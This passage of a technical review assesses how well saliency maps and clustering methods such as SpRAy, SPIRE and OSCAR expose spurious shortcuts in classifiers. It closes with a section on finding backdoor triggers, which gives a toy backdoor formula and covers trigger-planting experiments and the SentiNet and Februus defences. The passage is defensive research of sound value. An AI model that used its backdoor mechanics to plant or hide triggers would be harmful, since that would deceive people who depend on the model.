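The maps in the 2022 study also mostly failed to highlight the right area. For networks that relied on background blur, the known-cue scores were 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. The between-network false-alarm scores were 0.33 to 0.73, and were higher than the known-cue score for every method and task. The large mask doesn't fully explain the low known-cue scores, because the same four methods scored 0.58 to 0.70 against the strict background mask in the 2020 test, but 0.29 to 0.35 for blur on dog breeds, the most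 similar images. The networks and training data differed, but the contrast suggests that a change in background texture is harder for these methods than a change of scene.

An inconsistency in the paper makes the blur result less secure. Similarities for the bone-age blur networks are 0.49 to 0.92 in an appendix table but 0.13 to 0.21 in the main results. The paper doesn't define the measure in the appendix table, but it may be the same one, because the equivalent table for the tag has figures fairly close to the known-cue scores. Adebayo and colleagues have released their code, which is worth rerunning before relying on the blur figures.

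The study by Zhou and colleagues provides independent evidence from a stricter design. They collected photographs of similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves did not predict the label. They then altered the images in only one class by blurring the periphery, darkening the centre, shifting the colour of a stripe, adding noise to the pixels in a stripe, or adding a watermark. A network that does much better than 50% on such data must be using the change, so the doubt about the 2020 test does not apply here.

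Of the 100 networks they trained, 70% passed 95% accuracy. For these, they measured the share of the map that fell inside the altered region $F$:

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The region covers every place where a cue could appear, so a map that responds to a missing watermark still gets credit. The share should be close to 1, since nothing outside the region carries information about the label.

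No method was consistently close to 1. SHAP did best on average, with 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A map that spread its attribution evenly would get 40%. On average, pixels inside the region therefore received about 3.3 times as much attribution as pixels outside it, a difference that might be hard to see on a speckled map. Results varied with the kind of change, and SHAP on watermarks was the most reliable combination.

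Zhou and colleagues also varied how conspicuous each change was, for example by enlarging the watermark's letters or strengthening the blur. The share didn't consistently rise with visibility, except for SHAP on watermarks. It also didn't reliably rise during training, even though the networks came to depend more on the change. Tags are easier to detect than blur, but an auditor can't assume that a stronger blur will produce a clearer map.

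A possible alternative is TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept in the network's internal activations and doesn't produce a heat map. The auditor has to name the concept first and supply example images of it, so the method suits a cue she already suspects. In the 2022 study, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it also struggled with blur.

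The direct test works even when the spurious feature is blur. The blur networks in the 2022 study qualified because more than 85% of their predictions switched when the researchers blurred the background. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on blur, colour or brightness would do better to alter that property in some images and count how many predictions change than to study heat maps.

### Shortcuts in text

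Spurious features in text are usually words, so a saliency method can point to them exactly. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted invented words in film reviews and online comments. They then trained an LSTM (an older design that reads a text word by word) and BERT (a transformer language model from 2018) to classify the texts.

In the simplest case, a single word gave away the label. In the others, the word counted only if a second word was also present, or the order of two words decided the label. The networks reached almost 100% on test texts where only the planted words predicted the label, and networks that had never seen those words scored 50%. The researchers then measured precision, the share of the planted words among the method's top one or two words. The ranges below cover three datasets:

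| Method | Network | One word | Word plus context word | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient (length) | LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
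| LIME, 3,000 samples | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The plain gradient was excellent on BERT but mediocre on the LSTM. Gradient × input was perfect on the LSTM for single-word cues, but on one dataset its precision fell to 0.35 when the cue required two words. A precision of 0.5 on a two-word cue typically means that the method found only one of the words, and an auditor who sees only that word may not recognise it as part of a cue.

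Small choices in the calculation also mattered. A network represents each word by a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which software has to reduce to one score. Taking the length of the list gave the good BERT results above, while taking the mean gave 0.34 to 0.46. For example, the gradient $(3, -3)$ has a length of about 4.2 but a mean of zero, so taking the mean can make an important word disappear from the map. For integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from all zeros to the model's placeholder for a hidden word raised the precision for single words from 0.29–0.59 to 0.69–0.99.

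Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why such methods found single planted words only 12% to 13% of the time in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), which had used the mean. Attention weights, which some people read as a ready-made saliency map, did worse still in a test by Zhou and colleagues, who arranged beer reviews so that only the articles "a" and "the" predicted the label. The network was more than 97% accurate, but the articles received 8.6% of its attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

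These text experiments all date from 2021 and use classifiers with two labels, which are much simpler than language models that write whole answers. Bastings and colleagues warn that networks of another size or depth may behave differently. Their protocol is easier to reuse on other models than their ranking of methods. An auditor can plant a shortcut of the kind she suspects in a copy of the training data, train the same type of model on it, and use whichever method finds the planted words.

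## Searching many maps for a spurious feature nobody suspected

An auditor who suspects nothing doesn't know which cue to add, remove or plant. Adebayo and colleagues concluded in 2022 that saliency maps are ineffective when her images lack the cue. If some images contain it, the maps may highlight it, but she still has to notice those maps among many that look normal.

The number of maps needed depends on how common the cue is. If a fifth of the images in a class carry a tag, ten maps chosen at random will include at least one tagged image 89% of the time. If only 1% carry it, ten maps will include one about 10% of the time, and it would take about 300 maps to have a 95% chance. One bright corner among 300 maps is also easy to dismiss as noise.

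A single map can even be misleading. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021), Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar studied a network that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. When they removed the player from one photograph, the network failed to detect the racket, and when they removed the racket but left the player in, it still reported a racket. Yet the gradient map for the original photograph suggests that the network ignores the player.

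Plumb and colleagues also describe how slow it is to work through maps individually, since the user has to interpret each one and then look for a consistent pattern across them. Grouping the maps by similarity reduces this work. A cue that recurs in the same place should produce similar maps, so the auditor can look at a few examples from each group instead of judging every map.

### Spectral relevance analysis

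The best-known way to do this is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended signals.

SpRAy starts with a saliency map for every image in a class, usually from layer-wise relevance propagation. The auditor shrinks the maps to the same small size, which saves computation and makes the comparison less sensitive to fine detail. She then scores how similar each pair of maps is. For two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, a common choice is

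$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Many versions keep only each map's nearest neighbours and set the other similarities to zero.

The scores form a matrix $S$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $S$. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

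that have the smallest eigenvalues. If the maps fell into groups with no similarity between them, $L$ would have one eigenvalue of zero for each group. In practice, a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump suggest how many groups there are. The matching eigenvectors give every map a short list of coordinates, and maps from the same group end up close together.

For example, suppose four maps are each shrunk to two cells, the corner and the middle of the image. Two maps are bright in the middle, $(0.1, 0.9)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$, and two are bright in the corner, $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the similarity is 0.89 within each pair and at most 0.02 between pairs. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.014, 0.94 and 0.95, and the jump after the second indicates two groups. The second eigenvector is positive for one pair and negative for the other.

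A clustering algorithm can then separate the groups, or the auditor can plot the coordinates and mark the groups by hand. Either way, she finishes by looking at images from each group to work out what they have in common. SpRAy cannot determine whether a group reflects a fault, since horses photographed from the front and from the side may also produce different maps.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to horse photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design than a neural network. One group of maps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. Two more groups highlighted a copyright tag near the edge of the picture, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When the researchers removed it, the model no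 longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the model predicted "horse".

The tag suited the method well because it was common and nearly always in the same place. Anyone using relevance propagation should avoid rules whose results don't depend on the later layers.

### When few images contain the cue

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric versions, a cue agreed with the class in 98% of the images. In one task, recognising smiling faces, the cue was the opacity of a watermark. The watermark was bold on smiling faces and faint on unsmiling ones, with ten exceptions in each class.

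They obtained usable groups for five of nine datasets. When the cue was the background brightness of a synthetic picture, nearly every image ended up in the right group. For the smiling faces, they marked 42 images as exceptions to the usual pairing of watermark and smile. Of these, 13 were among the 20 real exceptions, which is far better than chance, but more than two thirds of the marked images were not exceptions. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, they found no usable groups.

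Even these results took a lot of work, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. Delzer and Bender instead drew many plots with different settings and marked the groups by hand. They knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results. Some easily readable heat maps of faces clustered badly, while poor-looking maps of the synthetic pictures clustered well.

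The network layer the maps came from was one of the most important settings. A middle layer separated the groups best for background brightness, and a layer near the output worked best for most other cues. Maps of internal layers are hard for people to read, but clustering them can separate cues that overlap in the picture, such as a colour cast and a background texture.

Two of the failures might have been useful in a real audit. Among breast cancer tissue images, SpRAy grouped some by a black bar that appeared only in healthy tissue. In the blond hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these cues as distractions because they wanted labels for the cues they had chosen, but an auditor with no particular suspicion would want to know about the black bar. Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the networks relied on either cue, so both are only leads.

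### Confirming a lead by changing the image

A group of similar maps shows that a network often responds to the same region, but the auditor still has to check that the cue in that region changes the prediction. The horse study checked this by removing the cue from some images and adding it to others.

DeGrave and colleagues used a similar approach on their COVID-19 classifiers. Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of a chest X-ray, whose style differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. The researchers also trained a generative network to make X-rays from either group look like those from the other, and it altered these markers too. When they swapped the markers between real X-rays, the classifiers' predictions changed.

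In ImageNet, the search has to cover 1,000 classes. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi took units near the output of a network and showed people the images that activated each unit most, with the active region highlighted. The reviewers judged whether the region was part of the object. Singla and Feizi then added noise to those regions and measured how much accuracy fell. They found that several widely used networks relied on spurious regions.

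Neuhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used a stricter test. They found candidate cues by splitting each class's internal features into components and looking at what activated each one. To confirm a cue, they collected real photographs that contained it but not the object, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds. If the network still predicts "hummingbird", the feeder alone can trigger the class. These photographs are unaltered, unlike images with added noise or a grey box.

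Plumb and colleagues used interventions to search for spurious patterns. Their method, SPIRE, takes every ordered pair of object types, hides one object in images that contain both, and measures how often the prediction for the other changes. COCO has 80 object types, which makes 6,320 pairs. The software sorts the pairs by this rate, and a person decides which of the strongest patterns are spurious.

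For tennis rackets, hiding the people changed the prediction 63% of the time. Ordinary photographs support this finding, because the network detected 86.6% of rackets when people were present and 41.2% when they weren't. This gap of 45.4 percentage points is smaller than 63%, perhaps partly because covering a person also damages the picture. Covering an equally large area elsewhere would show how much of the effect comes from the damage.

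SPIRE also finds cues that count against a class. For instance, a network can learn that a cat in the picture means there is no tie. A saliency map for "tie" that displays only positive evidence would miss this. But SPIRE in its basic form needs an outline of every object, so it cannot find a hospital tag or a colour cast that nobody has annotated.

### Comparing networks when the attribute is on record

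Many medical datasets record the patient's sex, the hospital and the scanner, even when nobody knows how these affect the image. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, use a recorded attribute like these to look for cues people may not be able to see. Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks: the network being tested, a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the recorded attribute.

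For every test image, the method divides each network's saliency map into regions and ranks them by average brightness. It then takes the median rank of each region over all the images. If the suspect relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's ranking more than the task alone would explain. Write $r_{TA}$ for the correlation between the suspect and the attribute network, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ for their correlations with the balanced reference. The partial correlation is

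$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{TA}$ is 0.5. If the suspect and attribute networks each correlate at 0.7 with the reference, $\rho$ is only 0.02, because the maps of all three networks highlight much the same regions. If each correlates at 0.1 with the reference, $\rho$ is 0.49, which suggests that the two networks share something that the reference does not.

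The researchers built suspect models with very strong shortcuts. In two of the datasets, only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the link between label and attribute. For hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, $\rho$ was 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the network and the choice of regions. For fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, it was 0.76 to 0.92, and for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans, it was 0.89. As the researchers added more training images that broke this link, $\rho$ fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

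A simpler test, using a small classifier to predict gender from a face network's internal features, would have missed the difference. The classifier's AUROC was 0.982 for a biased network and 0.972 for a balanced one. Both networks contained information about gender, but only the biased one relied on it heavily.

To test the regions OSCAR identified, the researchers turned down the network's features in shortcut regions and turned them up in task regions. This raised one face network's worst-subgroup accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. Moving the same values to the wrong places gave an average of only 21.1%, so the location mattered. Worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one chest X-ray network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in the other. A single map for the whole dataset fits X-rays less well than cropped faces because fluid can appear in different places in different patients.

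The significance test in OSCAR probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 has only 49 cells. Software enlarges the map and then divides it into as many as several hundred regions, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks. The controls with more balanced training data are more convincing.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), by Achara, Manickam and colleagues, runs the three-network comparison on each image separately to avoid relying on one map for a whole dataset. Each image gets one map of regions linked to the attribute and another of regions linked to the task. The researchers then sort these pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, using either K-means, which puts each image in one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets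 an image combine several patterns.

They learned the patterns and their error rates from half of the test images, then used them to rank the other half by risk. The table gives the share of all errors that fell in the riskiest 20% of images when they used matrix factorisation. Choosing 20% of the images at random would find 20% of the errors.

| Images and attribute | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
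|---|---|---|
| Faces, gender | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Birds, background | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| Tissue samples, hospital group | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| Skin lesions, data source | 40.2% | 31.5% |

An auditor with the attribute labels could beat 20% without any maps. A biased network mostly errs by following the shortcut, so she could check only images where the prediction agrees with it. Suppose the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of 1,000 test images, and the network gets 130 of those wrong and everything else right. Its prediction then agrees with the shortcut on 630 images, and a random 200 of these would contain about 32% of the errors. Most figures in the table are well above 32%, but the ResNet-50 result for skin lesions is not.

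The lists of risky images also varied between training runs. Two networks trained in the same way shared 26% to 53% of the images on their lists, compared with the 20% expected for two random lists.

A region scores highly if the suspect network and the attribute network both rank it higher than expected, but also if both rank it lower, so a bright cell on the map may be one that both networks give little weight to. Hiding the regions linked to the attribute narrowed the gap between the best and worst subgroups by 11.8 percentage points for the chest X-ray ResNet-50 but widened it by up to 9.7 points for the tissue ResNet-50.

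Both methods require someone to have recorded the attribute, but an auditor could run the comparison for each column of the metadata, including those nobody suspects. If "hospital" stands out, she has a reason to look for tags.

### Going back to the training images

A network can learn a cue only if the cue was in its training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) therefore traces a prediction to the parts of training images that influenced it, which could reveal a cue even when the test images lack it. Researchers had used related methods to look for planted words in text since at least 2021.

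Let $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$ be the gradient of the network's error on image $x$ with respect to its weights, which gives the direction in which training on that image would push them. The influence of a training image $x$ on a test image $x'$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Its derivative with respect to the pixels of the training image gives a saliency map:

$$s(x) = \cos\!\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x'),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\big), \qquad M(x) = \frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x}$$

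In one experiment, every training photograph of a sheep had a red square in the corner, and the photographs of cows did not. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one such image, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which did not reveal why the network was wrong. The most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and its Grad-CAM map highlighted the square.

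The quantitative evidence is for an easier case, in which the test image contains the cue. Bacha and George trained small networks on dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of dog images that had a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. As the networks came to rely on the patch, more of the brightest pixels in the training maps fell inside it. But the test images were ships with the patch added, so an ordinary saliency map might also have highlighted the patch. Nobody has measured how often the method reveals a cue that the test image lacks.

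To use it, an auditor needs the training images as well as the network, and has to compare each test image with all of them. This rules out many audits of purchased models. It could suit a developer who wants to know where a puzzling error came from.

### Describing the cue in words

Someone still has to look at each group of maps and name the common element. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) automate this step for sound. They silence short stretches of a clip to see which ones affect the classifier's output, and keep only the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then reads the descriptions of 30 clips from a class and proposes five recurring concepts that set it apart from the other classes. They accept a concept if at least three of the six models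 support it.

For each of five sounds, the researchers trained one classifier on clips that also contained a second sound and another on clips that did not. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse without the second sound, which happened in four cases:

| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
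| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The pipeline named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which might still lead an auditor to the right clips. It never reported a planted sound that the classifier had not learned to use.

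That last result is weaker than it seems. The clips for the classifiers trained without the second sound did not contain it, so the language models had no laughter to describe. The dog and clock pair is the only test of whether the pipeline leaves out a sound that is present but unused, and a clock may be hard to hear beside a barking dog. Running the ordinary applause classifier on clips with laughter would be a better test.

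The pipeline also reported concepts that nobody had planted, listing "beep" and "explosion" for the ordinary applause classifier. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to the language models misidentifying applause. They think the beeps may be abruptly cut music, since half of the clips had music tags. They consider such concepts possible real shortcuts, but they did not remove the music to check. An auditor would have to investigate both concepts.

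### What an audit would have to supply

| Method | Extra material it needs | Cues it suits |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Many images with the cue, and someone to interpret the groups | Cues that recur in one place |
| SPIRE | Outlines of objects | Objects that often appear together |
| OSCAR | A recorded attribute, balanced training data and aligned images | Cues linked to that attribute, even invisible ones |
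| Shortcut groups | The same, plus test labels to estimate risk | Several cues linked to one attribute |
| Training feature attribution | The training images | Cues missing from the test image |
| Audio pipeline | Clips with the cue, and models that can describe it | Sounds with a familiar name |

SpRAy needs the fewest extra labels, so it is a reasonable place to start when the auditor has thousands of images from varied sources. If she has only a few hundred images from one hospital, checking the metadata or the training images is more likely to help.

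### Correcting the network

After finding the cue, the developer still has to repair the network. The 2026 study by Delzer and Bender compares five correction methods on the same small datasets. One network had 99% accuracy on its validation images but 55.3% on a test set in which every combination of class and cue was equally common.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of images. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue and penalises sensitivity to that direction. Both require labels showing which images contain the cue. The study ran each method once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

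Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, doesn't need these labels. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction and asks an expert whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. The figures are average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue:

| Task | Before correction | DFR, true labels | DFR, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
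|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling faces | 51.3% | 57.5% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Breast tissue | 75.4% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the study's nine datasets when the other methods had the true labels. Bender helped to develop CFKD. The "expert" in these experiments was a network trained on unbiased data, which a developer in this position would not have. A human expert could replace the network, but would have to judge four altered versions of every image. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it normally uses images kept out of the original training, and here it had to reuse images from that training.

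The corrections were usually less effective with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. On the symmetric squares, however, RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. Delzer and Bender attribute such differences mainly to the validation data, which they used to choose the settings. With two validation images in a minority group, accuracy there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and its standard error can be as large as 35 percentage points. With 50 images, the standard error would be at most 7 points, so a developer may gain more from collecting counterexamples than from trying another correction method.

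## Locating a trigger in an image that contains it

An attacker normally keeps a backdoor's trigger secret, but an auditor may still find an image that contains it, for example among the inputs logged by a system that has misbehaved. The auditor would then want a saliency map of that image to highlight the trigger. Researchers can test precisely whether saliency maps do this, because they plant the trigger themselves and know which pixels it covers.

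### Why the trigger has to be present

Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and an attacker adds one more term:

$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

The trigger is a pair of bright pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. On any image where they add up to less than 1.5, the extra term is zero and stays zero under small changes, so the gradient at each pixel is $w_i$, as in the clean network. Integrated gradients from a black baseline are also the same in both networks, $w_i x_i$, because the two pixels only get brighter along the path and their sum never reaches 1.5. An auditor therefore can't detect the backdoor from either map on these images.

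At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the extra term adds $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ to the score and raises the gradient at each trigger pixel by 10. On the path for integrated gradients, both pixels have the value $\alpha$, so the term is active only when $2\alpha > 1.5$, which is the last quarter of the path. Each trigger pixel's attribution therefore rises by $10 \times \tfrac14 = 2.5$, for a total of 5, as completeness requires.

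An auditor could also switch the term on by chance. Integrated gradients with a white baseline instead of a black one give each of the two pixels an extra −2.5 on an image where both are black, because the baseline contains the trigger. If both pixels are at 0.7, SmoothGrad noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 switches the term on in about 36% of samples by raising the pixels' sum above 1.5. But a real trigger is usually a pattern of hundreds of pixels, which neither noise nor a plain baseline is likely to reproduce.

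In real networks the backdoor isn't a separate term, so it can also change the response to ordinary images, as the caricatures in Denain and Steinhardt's study showed. That change may not reveal the trigger, though. Even when an image contains the trigger, the plain gradient map may be dark there if the response has levelled off, as it did for the bright tag.

### Thirty-six networks with known triggers

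Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers that used the VGG-16, ResNet-50 or AlexNet architecture. Half had a single target class, and their trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either always in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger, which differed in texture, colour or shape.

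The researchers computed maps of 100 stamped images with seven methods. One of these, feature ablation, divides the image into a grid and hides one group of pixels at a time. They then ran an edge detector on each map and drew the smallest box around everything it found. Their first measure compares this box $B'$ with the true box $B$ around the trigger:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|}$$

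A box that covers exactly half of the trigger and nothing else scores 0.5, and so does a box that covers all of it but is twice as large. For the second measure, they put the original pixels back inside the detected box and recorded how often the network returned the right label. Averaging their results over the 18 networks with a single target gives these figures:

| Method | Overlap | Recovery, VGG-16 | Recovery, ResNet-50 | Recovery, AlexNet | Recovery, 20-pixel trigger | Recovery, 60-pixel trigger |
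|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 68% | 67% | 87% | 75% | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 70% | 78% | 72% | 80% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 39% | 88% | 52% | 67% | 47% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 72% | 88% | 62% | 76% | 70% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 44% | 60% | 71% | 82% | 48% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 64% | 75% | 73% | 80% | 61% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 81% | 85% | 79% | 94% | 67% |

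LIME had the best average recovery, but the overlap figures don't really support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that only LIME uncovers the whole trigger, since it ranks fourth on that measure. Its box sometimes matched the trigger perfectly, but on average it fit fairly poorly.

Overlap and recovery rate can disagree because a large box can remove a trigger without locating it precisely. On a ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an overlap of only 0.16 but a recovery rate of 100%. If the box always contained the trigger, its area was about six times the trigger's. A box around the entire image would restore every label but wouldn't help the auditor locate the trigger. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM instead highlighted only a small area inside the trigger.

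Most methods did worse on large triggers, although a large square is easier for a person to see. The plain gradient's average stayed steady, but its results moved in opposite directions on two architectures. With the trigger in the corner, its recovery rate fell from 73% to 24% on VGG-16 as the square grew from 20 to 60 pixels, and rose from 56% to 97% on ResNet-50. The VGG-16 maps marked only the edges of the larger squares. An auditor therefore can't assume that a ranking of methods on one architecture holds on another.

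The trigger's position mattered most for occlusion and feature ablation, which divide the image in a fixed way. A trigger in the corner may line up with the divisions, while one in a random place usually straddles several. For a 60-pixel trigger on VGG-16, occlusion's recovery rate was 45% in the corner and 9% in a random place. Lin and colleagues used default settings, so a smaller window or step might help, but it would take longer. Feature ablation already needed more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

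Some of their results for the networks with eight targets appear to rest on very few images. For randomly placed triggers that differ in shape, every recovery rate is a multiple of 1/4 on VGG-16 and of 1/7 on ResNet-50, which suggests that the rates were calculated from only four and seven images respectively. The single-target results don't show this pattern.

The box makes the overlap scores somewhat too low, because one stray speck on the far side of the map stretches it across the picture, whereas a person would probably ignore the speck. The study also has no normal network for comparison, which is a more serious problem because some methods would highlight the sharp edges of a grey square in any network.

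### Beating an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 on ImageNet with trigger patches such as a smiley face, a clownfish and a green star, each 64 pixels wide and placed at random. They blurred the borders of the patches so that the networks would not just learn to respond to sharp edges. They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images containing a trigger, and correlated each resulting map, pixel by pixel, with a mask showing where the patch was. As a baseline, they scored a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, in the same way.

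Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling beat it only slightly on average. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did not beat it on average. An edge detector would produce the same picture for a normal network, so a saliency map that matches the patch no better than the edge detector does is weak evidence that the network being examined relies on the patch.

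Casper and colleagues' scoring method may explain part of this failure. Their maps had values between −1 and 1, and the sign of each value affects its correlation with the mask. Suppose the trigger in the example above is one bright and one dark pixel, so that the extra term is $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$. When the trigger is present, this term adds 10 to the gradient at the first pixel and −10 at the second. The mask has a 1 at both, so the contributions cancel and the correlation is zero. A map of absolute values would highlight both pixels and nothing else. Captum, the library they used, returns absolute values for the plain gradient by default but keeps the signs of integrated gradients, which is consistent with the plain gradient scoring higher.

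Occlusion worked well here but did poorly on randomly placed triggers in the 2020 study. The two studies used different scores, and probably different window sizes. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that work together. The last problem arises, for example, if the extra term is $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$ and its output is capped at 5. Either pixel alone then produces the full effect, so hiding them one at a time changes nothing.

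### Finding the image and finding the trigger

Denain and Steinhardt reported AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 for backdoors, which look much better than these results, but their test measured something different. In their comparison with reference models, a map only had to look unusual and did not have to highlight the trigger.

In an example from Lin and colleagues, the saliency map for a photograph of a harvester highlights the harvester when the trigger is absent. When the trigger, a yellow square, is added in the corner, the network predicts "tench", a kind of fish, and the map highlights some hay and none of the square. Normal networks would presumably still highlight the harvester, so a comparison with them would flag the image as highly anomalous. That would be enough for an auditor who wants to know which inputs to quarantine, but the map would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the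 trigger looks like into investigating the hay.

Conversely, if the maps of normal networks also outline the yellow square, the overlap is high but the comparison shows nothing unusual.

### Defences that act on the highlighted region

An auditor can test whether a highlighted region is a trigger by pasting it into other images. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a detector based on this idea. A normal network may rely on a dog's face to recognise a dog, but pasting that face into pictures of cars and chairs rarely makes the network classify them all as dogs. A trigger has to work on almost any image, so pasting it should change most predictions.

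The detector first computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps every area above 15% of the maximum. It trims this region by subtracting the maps of other classes that may be in the picture. It then pastes what remains onto 100 clean images and counts how many switch to the predicted class. A large region could change predictions just by covering up parts of the image, so the detector repeats the test with the region filled with noise and records how confident the network remains. A trigger should change many predictions in the first test, while its noise-filled version should leave the network's confidence high in the second. The detector learns the normal range of these results from clean images alone and flags anything well outside it.

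On a face-recognition network with a backdoor, Chou and colleagues' method caught 365 of the 368 images that fooled the network and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean images. On a road-sign detector that mistook stop signs with a yellow flower for warning signs, it caught 114 of 134 (85%) and wrongly flagged 13% of clean signs. They attribute the difference to the road-sign network's coarser heat maps, which highlighted parts of the sign as well as the flower.

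*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) cleans every image without first deciding whether it contains a trigger. It cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights most, repaints the hole with a generative network and passes the result to the classifier. The repainting is necessary because leaving the hole unfilled can reduce accuracy by up to 10%.

| Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after |
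|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
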